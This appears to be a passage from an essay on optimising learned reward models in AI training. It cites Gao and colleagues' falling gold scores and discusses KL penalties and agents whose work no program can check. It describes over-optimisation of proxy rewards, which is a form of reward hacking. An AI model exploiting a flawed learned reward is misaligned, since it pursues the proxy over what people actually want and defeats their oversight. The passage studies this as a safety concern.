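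The two explanations overlap in the case of AI. Developers can already maximise a learned reward effectively, as Gao and colleagues' falling gold scores showed, and the hard part is obtaining a reward worth maximising. A learned reward is an estimate, so the engineers' reason for hedging applies to it. However, it is often harder to check whether a learned reward has improved. The plant's engineers can compare their thermometer with a better one, but for many things people care about, there is no better instrument than the human judgements from which the reward was learned.

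Some AI developers have followed the same pattern as engineers, dropping or weakening the KL penalty mainly where a program can check the answers. Their success is not evidence that the same would work for an agent that manages a hospital's supplies, because no program can check most of what matters there.
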